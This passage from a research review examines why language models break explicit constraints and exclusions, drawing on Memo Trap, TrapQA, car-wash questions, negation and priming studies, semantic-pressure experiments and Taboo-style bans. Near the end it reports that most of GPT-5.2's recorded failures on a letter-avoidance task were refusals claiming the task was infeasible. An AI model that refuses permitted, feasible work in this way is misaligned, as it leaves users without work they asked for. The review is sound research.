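Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier task that distracts models from the real one. In Memo Trap, the easier task would be completing the saying. On this account, small models can do neither task and score at about chance. Medium-sized models can complete the saying but can't change its ending, so they score below chance. Large models can also follow the instruction, so their scores rise again. This would explain why a small model's 54.6% is poor evidence that it was following instructions.

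They then put one solved example, chosen at random from the same dataset, before each question. Performance no longer fell steadily with model size on the four tasks where it had done so before. Redefine's curve became flat, the other three turned upward, and the 540-billion-parameter model improved on all four. An example of a different redefinition shows what kind of answer the user wants without weakening anything the model has learned about π. The largest model could therefore obey more often than its first scores suggested, and some of its errors may have come from misunderstanding an unusual task.

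Given one solved example, the largest model still did little or no better than the smallest on Memo Trap. Accuracy rose in models with at least 8 billion parameters when the example also included step-by-step reasoning and the models wrote out their own reasoning before answering. The gain on Redefine was only about 6 percentage points, and only in the largest model. Wei and colleagues point out that most users don't supply solved examples, so scores without one are closer to ordinary use.

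### Memo Trap with reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes answers worse, and reran the prize-winning tasks. More reasoning did not, on the whole, make answers on these older tasks worse.

On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned more, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning on. The comparisons differ slightly, because users can't turn reasoning off in o3 and o4-mini. Gema and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high settings for those two models, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop appeared between no extended reasoning and some.

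More time to reason doesn't always help a model follow the instruction, as Claude Sonnet 4's drop on one task shows. This suggests that the familiar ending is not only a reflex that rereading the instruction would correct, but one task in one model is weak evidence. A model that reasons at length may write out the familiar saying, which then becomes part of the context from which it predicts its answer. The experiment did not test this explanation.

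Another experiment by Gema and colleagues suggests that recognising a famous problem can mislead a model even when the real question is trivial. They asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, but worded the question to resemble a famous paradox. When the prompt set the amount of reasoning, o3 did better as they added more irrelevant puzzle sentences. They think the additions made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the simple question instead. o3's mistake resembles GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat in Schrödinger's box. In both cases the model misread the question, which is not an override because the user stated no constraint for it to break.

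### TrapQA's account of shortcuts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried to separate missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. They proposed a mathematical account of the failure and built a test called TrapQA, with one part about scientists and one about everyday decisions.

In their account, a model answers in two steps. It first picks out a key, a feature of the prompt that indicates what the question is about. It then retrieves a task, such as a fact or relation it has learned to connect with that key. The same prompt can suggest more than one combination of key and task, each leading to an answer. According to this account, the model weighs these combinations partly by how often they occurred in training.

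In their main illustration, a prompt describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did *not* formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The right answer is Fermi, but texts about special relativity nearly always mention Einstein, so a model may follow that association and ignore the "not". The case is hypothetical, like the red-fruit example, and is similar to knowledge overshadowing.

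Let π be how common a combination of key and task was in training, and let c be how confidently that combination leads to its answer. For a wrong answer (the shortcut) and a right one, the account gives approximately

P(wrong) / P(right) ≈ [π(wrong) / π(right)] × [c(wrong) / c(right)]

If the wrong combination was more common in training than the right one, and its answer follows from it with at least as high a probability, the ratio is above 1 and the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.

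This result depends on three assumptions: the model considers only the two candidates and the tasks connected with them, each combination leads almost entirely to its own answer, and once the prompt has named the candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative plausibility, so training frequency alone decides between them.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these assumptions. It amounts to supposing that the constraint has no effect on the choice, which is what premise 5 needs evidence for. Hu and colleagues say they chose it to keep the mathematics manageable. They expect it to hold best when the two candidates seldom appeared together in training, and to fail when the model has learned to tell them apart.

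They also give a more general version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any combination by a factor of up to B. The wrong combinations are then certain to outweigh the right ones only if they were more than B² times as common in training. If B is 5, that means more than 25 times as common. This condition is more realistic, but it doesn't establish how large B is for a real model and a real exclusion. A model that gives enough weight to "not" could overcome even a very large difference in frequency.

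A further theorem sets a minimum for the gap between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal reader. Suppose the right answer is Fermi, and the model gives Einstein 0.6 and Fermi 0.4, while the ideal reader gives them 0 and 1. The model puts Einstein ahead by 0.2 and the ideal reader puts Fermi ahead by 1, so the gap is at least half the sum of these two leads, or 0.6. The theorem applies whatever the cause of the model's error, so it is not evidence that frequency caused it.

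### Choosing between two scientists

To build the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and found the pairs with the most similar careers. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In one question, the description fits both Einstein and the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, but the final fact, that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, rules out Einstein. After checks, 2,925 questions remained.

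The models first chose between two candidates given only their names. In separate conversations, they answered a yes-or-no question about each candidate, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. These questions test whether the models know the facts they need. In a third condition, the prompt included full profiles of both candidates. The models had no access to web search. The table gives the results in per cent.

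| Model | Reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90 | 18.99 | 60.66 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22 | 2.62 | 36.26 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23 | 34.46 | 55.10 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56 | 6.04 | 45.31 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50 | 2.01 | 78.08 | 0.00 |
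| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15 | 2.59 | 80.43 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76 | 7.91 | 57.56 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26 | 6.25 | 53.00 | 0.00 |

Error rates range from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini's low rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions. More reasoning cut Claude's and DeepSeek's errors by more than two-thirds, but it reduced GPT-5.2's only a little and slightly increased Gemini's.

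The questions state the decisive fact, so the constraint is explicit. The probes test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, which few other studies do. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly.

Those shares are probably somewhat too high, because a model can pass a yes-or-no probe by luck. If it knows one of the facts and guesses the other, it will get both right half the time. Guessing could matter a good deal for DeepSeek without reasoning, which got exactly one probe right on 39% of the questions. It can't explain much for Gemini, which got exactly one right on less than 3%. Yet Gemini got both probes right for about four-fifths of the questions it answered wrongly, so some models clearly have the facts and fail to use them.

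When the prompt supplied the profiles, errors almost disappeared, and six of the eight settings had none. The names and what the models had learned about them were unchanged, so learned associations rarely overrode the relevant facts once those facts were in the prompt. The models seem to have trouble retrieving the decisive fact and applying it while answering another question. A user who excludes apples has already put the decisive fact in the prompt, so that request is closer to the condition in which the models did well.

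Hu and colleagues did not ask the TrapQA questions without the decisive fact, so we don't know which scientist the model would have chosen. If it would have chosen the right scientist, or had no preference, its error was not an override.

### Fame and frequency

Hu and colleagues tested whether the model favours famous people, which is the closest they came to measuring its prior preference. They gave each scientist a fame score based on the length of their Wikipedia page and its number of views and external links. If models simply chose the name they had seen most often, they should make more mistakes when the wrong candidate is more famous.

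In all eight settings, models made errors less often when the wrong candidate was more famous than the correct one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had an error rate of 8.20% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.52% otherwise. The rates were 17.40% and 34.19% for Claude with low reasoning, and 34.69% and 41.25% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.30% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. Every model also did better on questions in which at least one candidate was in the top 1% by fame.

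A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Consistent with this, models that got only one of the two probes right made more errors when they missed the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate than when they missed the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%. Frequency may therefore make a model more likely to choose a name, but it also gives the model the information it needs to reject that name. Apples are common enough in training data that any model will have learned what the word refers to.

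Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a more specific association, for example between a person and a university or an award. This could be right, since the ten questions answered incorrectly under all eight settings concern education, awards, political offices and occupations. But they did not measure how strong any of these associations are. Without access to the training data, they could not observe π, the central quantity in the theory. They acknowledge that they can't identify unequal frequency as the unique cause of each error.

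The results support the claim that models can learn a fact and still break a constraint that depends on it. They don't show that repeated training text causes this, and the fame results count against the simplest version of that explanation.

### Everyday decisions

The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, with two possible actions in place of the scientists. In one, a mechanic is waiting to watch a compact tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Claude got 16.2% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%. Of the 500 questions, 211 got a wrong answer from at least one model.

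The constraints that Hu and colleagues describe as stated in the prompt are stated only in a loose sense. In the tractor question, the reader learns what the mechanic plans to do and has to infer that the tractor must be there. The researchers even removed questions in which the constraint was too explicit. A model that answers "walk" may not have made the inference, so most of these failures don't meet the first requirement for an override.

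The evidence about frequency is also indirect. The researchers started from a collection of word associations, in which people gave the first word that came to mind in response to another. A model may well have learned the same associations from text, but the collection doesn't measure how often they appear in any model's training data.

### The car wash

The tractor question is a variation on one that spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, though the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

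This looks like a frequent association, between short distances and walking, beating a constraint. But the constraint is implicit, and the failure can therefore begin earlier than an override does. Li and colleagues looked at what the hidden constraint does to a model's preference, using seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. They defined a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

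A positive score means the model prefers walking. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model fully understood that the car must come along, its score for the car wash should stay negative at every distance.

None of the seven models behaved like that. The car-wash score fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop score, only lower. The constraint reduced the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, which divides the odds of "walk" by about 7 to 24,000. Even so, six models still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

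The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but less impressively, because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. The constraint lowered its scores by about 2.5, which would bring +0.9 down to about −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favour of driving. In several of the models that failed, the constraint shifted scores further towards driving, but those models started with a much stronger preference for walking.

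An explicit exclusion may work the same way, by subtracting from the score of the forbidden answer. If so, whether a model obeys depends on how strongly it already preferred that answer, as premise 5 suggests. Li and colleagues did not test exclusions, and a stated constraint might well have a larger effect than a hidden one.

There is more evidence that the strength of the competing preference matters. A set of everyday questions given to 14 models included 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. Models did worst when an object had to be in a particular place, as in the car-wash question. They got 61.5% of those questions right, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of hidden constraint.

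### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that tends to recommend driving can also answer the car-wash question correctly without noticing the constraint. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The constraint applies in only one version of each pair, so the right action changes. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the judges largely agreed.

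They then took the rate at which each model chose the cautious action when the constraint was present and subtracted the rate when it was absent. A model that always drives would score 0, and one that drives only when necessary would score 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in essentially every scenario that called for it, but also in 18% of those that didn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 (92% minus 31%) and Llama 4 Scout 0.41 (80% minus 39%). The human judges scored 0.87.

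All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, which is the reverse of duplication bias. But the original failure remained. In a scenario about getting new tyres for a car at a shop across the street, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests instead of such pairs. One request, for example, involved moving water with a slotted spoon. They surrounded the problem in each request with irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and refused in 54.8% of cases, and the worst did so in 8.8%. These figures don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused a model to fail.

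In many cases a model pointed out the problem and then carried on regardless. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this 86.2% of the time after noticing the problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it noticed and refused. It noticed and complied on 44.0% of all requests, and noticed and refused on 27.1%, so a fairer figure is about 60%, which is still high.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This result is less surprising because they had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, and it doesn't show whether the models could have answered correctly in cases where they never mentioned the problem.

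The two studies also had different results on whether a general warning helps. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible made it avoid many more traps. But every request they used contained a trap, so a model that had only become more likely to object to any request would also improve. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its answers when the constraint was present, but made it apply absent constraints 5 percentage points more often.

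Stating the hidden fact helped more. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's colour. The relevant clause raised the rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout, 12 in GPT-OSS-120B and 11 in Qwen3-32B. It raised the rate by no more than 7 points in the other models, most of which already missed few constraints. Some failures on hidden constraints therefore disappear when the user states the constraint, so error rates on car-wash questions don't measure how often models ignore something a user has actually said.

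## Why requests to exclude something fail

An exclusion has to name the thing the user doesn't want, so "Name some red fruits, excluding apples" puts the word "apples" into the text from which the model predicts its answer. Unlike an instruction to reply in French, which affects the answer from its first word, the exclusion matters only when the model is about to name a fruit, and it has to stay in force until the last fruit on the list.

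Premise 6 is that requests to exclude something fail because the recalled content is too strong. The evidence partly supports this. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the more likely a word is without a ban, the more often the model uses it despite the ban. But a strong preference for a word doesn't have to come from repeated text, and some failures have other causes. Several models also follow most bans when they have other words to choose from.

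### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model has a strong prior preference for the item. The exclusion makes the model less likely to list it, but its initial probability was so high that the model often still lists it. In a hypothetical example, the exclusion might lower the probability of apples from 90% to 60%. If this is the cause, obscure items should be easy to exclude. A model that had a 1% chance of listing loganberries should almost never list them after a user has ruled them out. Duplication bias is a version of this explanation in which the preference comes from repeated text.

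Another possible explanation is priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to produce it, even if the user mentions it only to forbid it. For example, a request to exclude loganberries might raise their probability from 1% to 10%. If so, models should sometimes include forbidden items that they would rarely have offered otherwise, and they should do this less often when the request describes the item without naming it.

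The model may also misread the negation. It might ignore "excluding", which would leave apples at 90%, or treat it as "including". If so, failures should depend more on the wording of the request than on the excluded item.

These causes can occur together and can be hard to tell apart. A model that treats "excluding" as "including" will make apples more probable, as priming would.

### Early tests of negation and priming

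Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found evidence of both misread negation and priming. They tested several models, including BERT, a Google model that fills in a blank in a sentence. They added "not" to each statement in LAMA, a collection of facts that Kang and Choi also used later.

The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the second. For most models and types of fact, the ranking of possible answers hardly changed when Kassner and Schütze added a negation.

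One test of priming put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of an incomplete statement. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". The test used only statements that BERT had completed correctly without the extra word. When the extra word was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly, BERT lost between 30% and 100% of its correct answers, depending on the type of fact. A random word did less damage for every type. Mentioning a word can therefore have the most effect when the model was already inclined to use it. Much of the damage remained even when 20 neutral sentences separated the extra word from the statement.

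Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handled negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. When they trained a model on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, it still did poorly on new statements. But after further training to label statements true or false, it labelled every new one correctly.

None of these models had been instruction-tuned, and nobody asked them to leave anything out. The study is useful mainly because it introduced two explanations that researchers have since tested on chat models.

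### Negation and priming in newer models

Negative wording can also cause errors when the instruction names what the user wants. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked models to write an exact number of words. They succeeded about 49% of the time when the instruction was positive. With negative wordings such as "Use no word count except N", success fell by 12.2 to 30.5 percentage points. Priming is an unlikely cause, because N is the number the user wants. However, "no word count except N" is a double negative, which makes it harder to follow than a simple exclusion such as "excluding apples".

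Some of the evidence for priming comes from *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), named after the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Mann and colleagues gave each model a topic, told it not to mention a certain word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the nine models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than after the longest added texts. They call this effect ironic rebound.

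Their main measure doesn't quite test priming, though. It compares a ban followed by a little text with the same ban followed by a lot of text, assuming that the ban's influence has faded by the end of the longer text. But almost any recently mentioned word might become less probable as more text follows, so showing that a ban backfires requires a comparison with a prompt that contains no ban. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 and OPT, had also not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, showed little or no rebound.

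Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that banned a concept with prompts that didn't. For example, they asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to describe an Arctic environment, and in some versions told it not to mention a white bear. Across 17 concepts, the model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt didn't mention it, in 48.3% when told to include it, and in none when told to leave it out.

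Simple classifiers trained to detect the concept from the model's internal activity found it most easily when the prompt asked for it, less easily when the prompt banned it, and least easily when the prompt didn't refer to it. A ban therefore leaves traces of the concept inside the model, but that doesn't mean the model will use the word, because it may need to represent the concept to avoid it.

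The count of zero mentions may understate how often the model broke the ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati removed answers that broke the ban from their analyses of the banned condition, and it is unclear whether they did so before counting mentions. If they did, the count would be zero however often the model had failed.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gives the most direct test of whether prior preference predicts failure. Rana corrected several errors in the first version of this preprint and reran all the experiments for the current one. In the first version, for example, the measure of preference counted overlapping spellings more than once, and Rana classified failures without checking whether successes showed the same signs.

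Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 2,500 prompts that each call for a particular word. Rana divided the prompts equally between idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), common sense, creative completions and surreal sentences. The model always had to answer in one word, and one version of each prompt also banned the expected word, such as "beans" or "Paris". Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt containing a ban, 40,000 in total.

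Semantic pressure, written P0, is the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it:

P0 = Σ P(v) · P(end | v)

The sum runs over spellings v of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". P(v) is the probability that the answer begins with that spelling. P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 and "paris" 0.05, and each has a 98% chance of ending there, the pressure is (0.90 + 0.05) × 0.98, or about 0.93.

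Rana then fitted a curve for the probability p that an answer breaks the ban:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. At a pressure of 0.1, z is −2.67 and the curve gives about 6%. At 0.9, z is −0.47 and it gives about 39%. The observed rates were 5% for prompts with pressure below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. The three groups in between had rates of 14%, 21% and 22%.

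These results fit the prior-preference explanation, but they also show that the ban often works. Even at a pressure of 1, where the model would be certain to give the word if it weren't banned, the curve predicts that the model will obey the ban 55% of the time.

Pressure also says much more about averages than about individual prompts. The curve accounts for 93% of the variation between the five group averages. For single answers, the corresponding measure of fit, McFadden's pseudo-R², is only 0.165 on a scale where 0 means that pressure doesn't help to predict violations at all. (The two measures are not directly comparable, and some of the variation between single answers comes from random sampling.)

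Among the 903 prompts with the highest pressure, the model broke the ban on 438 and obeyed it on 465 under greedy decoding. All of these prompts had a strongly preferred answer, so the strength of the preference can't be the only factor in whether a ban works.

### What happens in the last layers

Rana examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-7B to find out why some bans fail. The model processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result at each position separately. Both add to a running internal state, and after the last layer the model uses that state to give every possible token a score called a logit. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

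Researchers can convert a model's internal state into probabilities after any layer, as if that layer were the last. The expected word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, with or without the ban, and rose only in layers 22 to 27. On high-pressure prompts where the ban failed, the final probability was 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it. Where the ban succeeded, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22. The two groups had almost the same probability without the ban, but differed greatly in how much the ban lowered it.

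Rana then calculated how much each component added to the forbidden word's logit. On high-pressure prompts with a ban, the feed-forward network in the last layer added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The difference between failures and successes is therefore about seven times larger in the feed-forward network. These figures cover only the forbidden word. Its probability also depends on the logits of other words, which the same components may have raised or lowered.

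Rana found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. These results don't support the idea that a ban fails because the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "Do not".

Next, Rana used activation patching, which changes the model's internal state directly. While the model processed a prompt with a ban, Rana replaced its state at the point of answering, one layer at a time, with the state from the version without the ban. Replacing the state in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. In successes, replacing it in the last layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. In failures, replacing it in layers 20 to 27 lowered that probability by up to 0.15.

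The increase in the last layer is expected, since replacing the final state produces the prediction the model would have made without a ban. Early replacements had no effect, which is more informative because it shows that the ban affects the answer position only in later layers. Early layers may still process the ban at other positions, and later layers can use that information.

The 250 prompts Rana chose for patching over-represent failures at low pressure, which make up about 10% of all failures but 20% of those in the sample. In low-pressure failures, the ban usually raises the word's probability, so the patching results for failures exaggerate how often bans backfire.

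### How often the mention backfires

Under greedy decoding, the model produced the banned word for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Rana sorted these failures by comparing P0 with P1, the word's probability when the ban is present.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 39.9% |

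The ban also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of successes, so a rise doesn't always lead to failure. But a rise was twice as common in failures, which suggests that priming contributes to some of them.

Low-pressure prompts, where the model was already unlikely to use the banned word, give the best evidence of priming. On the 62 of these prompts where the ban failed, it had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. On the 942 where it succeeded, it had lowered the probability by an average of 0.02. Weighted by the number of prompts, the average change was close to zero, because large increases on a few prompts offset small reductions on the rest. On high-pressure prompts, the same calculation gives an average reduction of about 0.56.

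The 27.2% is a rough estimate of how many failures priming causes. It counts every rise in probability, however small, even though running the same prompt in a different batch typically changed a probability by 0.003. A rise from 0.97 to 0.98 may mean only that the ban had no effect. The probability could also rise because the model misread "do not use" as "use", not because of priming.

The group with little or no change is also ambiguous, because the model may have misread or ignored the ban, or it may have had a very strong preference for the word. Suppose a ban lowers a word's probability from 99.9% to 95%. The odds in favour of the word fall roughly fifty-fold, from 999 to 1 to 19 to 1, but the probability falls by only 0.049. Rana's method would put this case in the middle row of the table, even though the ban had a considerable effect on the model.

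The explanation from prior preference best fits the failures in which the ban lowered the banned word's probability by more than 0.1, which Rana calls override failures. They are the largest group but make up less than half of all failures. Overall, Rana describes most failures as cases where the suppression never takes effect in the final layers, but this does not explain why it takes effect for one strongly preferred word and not for another.

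All of this evidence comes from single-word answers by one fairly small model. The comparison of successes and failures is also partly circular, as Rana acknowledges, because a failure is by definition a case where the word was still probable after the ban.

### Pressure is not a count of copies

Semantic pressure measures how strongly the model tends to give a word, but not where that tendency comes from. Rana did not count how often any of the words, sentences or associations occur in Qwen's training data.

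Some of the prompts probably depend on repetition. People nearly always write idioms in the same form, and many web pages state that Paris is the capital of France. But an invented sentence can have high pressure too. One of Rana's surreal prompts includes the phrase "Spawn the oracle at the seam ___ the stairs forget their numbers", and the expected word is "where". This sentence is very unlikely to be in the model's training data. If the model gives "where" a high probability, the reason is grammar, which it has learned from many sentences with other words.

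This matters for premise 6 because the argument requires both that repeated text creates a strong preference and that this preference overrides the request to exclude something. Memorisation studies support the first claim, at least when the prompt resembles the original text, and Rana's curve supports the second. But no study here measures both effects in the same model, so we don't know how many failed exclusions result from repetition.

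An experiment could test this by comparing words that have the same pressure but complete either a repeated idiom or an invented sentence. If models broke the ban more often for the idiom, repetition would have an effect beyond making the word likely. If the rates were equal, repetition would matter only as one of several things that make a word likely. Rana's fitted curve combines all five types of prompt, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes.

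### Bans that models obey

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) reported that bans were among the instructions that models followed best. Mittal tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on requests with one checkable condition, such as avoiding certain words or ending with a set phrase. In some versions the model also had to answer trivia questions, solve arithmetic problems or summarise an article.

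The additional work often made models break their instructions. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced the rate at which DeepSeek ended its answer with the required phrase by 50 percentage points, and reduced the rate for each of the other models by 17. The extra problem did not affect how often o4-mini and DeepSeek avoided forbidden words, and Llama's rate rose by 6 points. It had almost as little effect on how often models obeyed a ban on commas, although DeepSeek's rate fell by 11 points.

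Each figure comes from only six requests, run three times each, so Llama's improvement of about 6 points is a single answer out of 18. But the bans also worked in a separate experiment that combined up to five conditions with up to three arithmetic problems. The models avoided the forbidden words in 99% to 100% of answers and never used a comma when commas were forbidden.

Mittal suggests that a ban is easier to maintain because it applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase matters only at the end, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the instruction. If so, having to keep an exclusion in force until the right moment is probably not the main reason exclusions fail.

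These results conflict with Rana's less than they first appear to. An arithmetic problem distracts the model from the ban, but it doesn't make the model more likely to use the forbidden word when there is no ban. Mittal also did not run the requests without the ban, so we can't tell how often the models would have used the words anyway. If the words' semantic pressure was low, Rana's results would lead us to expect good compliance.

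In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared how often models avoided words they were likely to use, with and without being told to avoid them. They gave two models 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using several closely related words. Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, kept to the rules 34.0% of the time when it wasn't told the forbidden words and 91.2% of the time when it was.

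OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved from 24.7% to 72.2% without reasoning, and reached 97.4% with reasoning. Some of the gain from reasoning may come from a penalty for repeated tokens, which Candussio and colleagues applied only in the reasoning runs. If the penalty covered the prompt, where the forbidden words appear, it would have made those words less likely even without reasoning.

People also break these rules. Human players followed them in 82.1% of quick, speech-like descriptions, 97.5% of carefully written ones, and 91.2% of descriptions of a shared set of words. Words with the same root as a forbidden word counted as errors, and made up most of the errors in the quick descriptions.

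Gemma is smaller than the model Rana tested, yet it broke the rules of Taboo in only 8.8% of its descriptions, while Rana's model broke the ban in 44% of its answers to high-pressure prompts. The most likely reason is that a description can take many forms. Someone who can't use "bark" to describe a dog can mention a tail or a lead. Rana's model had to complete "The capital of France is" with one word other than "Paris", but no other word is correct. A request for red fruits still allows cherries and strawberries, so in this respect it is closer to Taboo.

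### Lists with exceptions

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested recent models on requests like the red-fruit example, which ask for a list with a named exception. The closest work is *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a set of 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items. Without extended reasoning, none of the 34 models tested scored above 37% on a combined measure of how complete and accurate the lists were.

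Some of the questions contain exclusions. One asks which artists were nominated for an MTV award for best pop video in 2022 but did not win. This resembles "red fruits, excluding apples", but the question doesn't name the artist to leave out, so a model that includes the winner may have ignored the condition or may not know who won. The main scores don't separate questions with exclusions from the rest. Scores rose sharply when the prompt included the Wikipedia page with the answer, so the main difficulty seems to be that models recall too few facts rather than too many.

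A test would ask for lists on many subjects, with and without exclusions, and would exclude both common and obscure items. If models listed apples when told not to, but never loganberries, prior preference would be the likely cause. If they listed loganberries only when the user mentioned them, priming would be more likely. If they failed about equally often on common and obscure items, but less often with a different wording, the negation would probably be the cause. Finding out whether repetition created the preference would also require a model with public training data.

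The test would also need a careful definition of failure. A program that searches for "apples" would mark down a list that begins "Here are some red fruits other than apples", even if every fruit on it was acceptable. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. In one task, models had to write without using a certain letter, and a program recorded 5,267 failures. About 90% of GPT-5.2's recorded failures were refusals, in which the model used the letter while explaining that the task was not feasible. Claude 4.7 Opus had 146 recorded failures. In only 72 of them had it tried to follow the rule and broken it in the text itself. In 46 others, it had used the letter while restating the rule.

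## What reduces the failure, and what that shows about its cause

Deduplication, which the first version of the survey recommended, makes models copy far less of their training data, but the main studies of it did not measure whether models then follow instructions more often. Changes to decoding and to later training make models follow conditions better, even though the memorised text stays in the model. This suggests that strong memorisation is only part of the cause.

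### How developers find copies

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* uses one method for repeated passages and another for near-identical documents.

To find repeated passages, a program joins the whole corpus into one long string. It then takes the text from each position to the end and sorts these pieces alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted pieces are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". "Ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two pieces that begin with it are next to each other in the list. Repeated passages in a corpus end up next to each other in the same way, so the program only has to compare each piece with the next one. It removes repeats of at least 50 tokens.

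To find near-identical documents, a program splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. For example, counting words instead of tokens, "Popular red fruits include apples, cherries and strawberries" has four runs. Replacing "cherries" with "raspberries" changes three of them, so the two sentences share one of seven distinct runs and have a similarity of 0.14.

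A technique called MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the documents in full. It turns each run into a number and keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature. With the paper's settings, the chance that the program flags a pair of documents with similarity s is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The program flags about 2% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6, 30% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.8. It then compares the flagged pairs more closely.

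### What deduplication achieved in 2021

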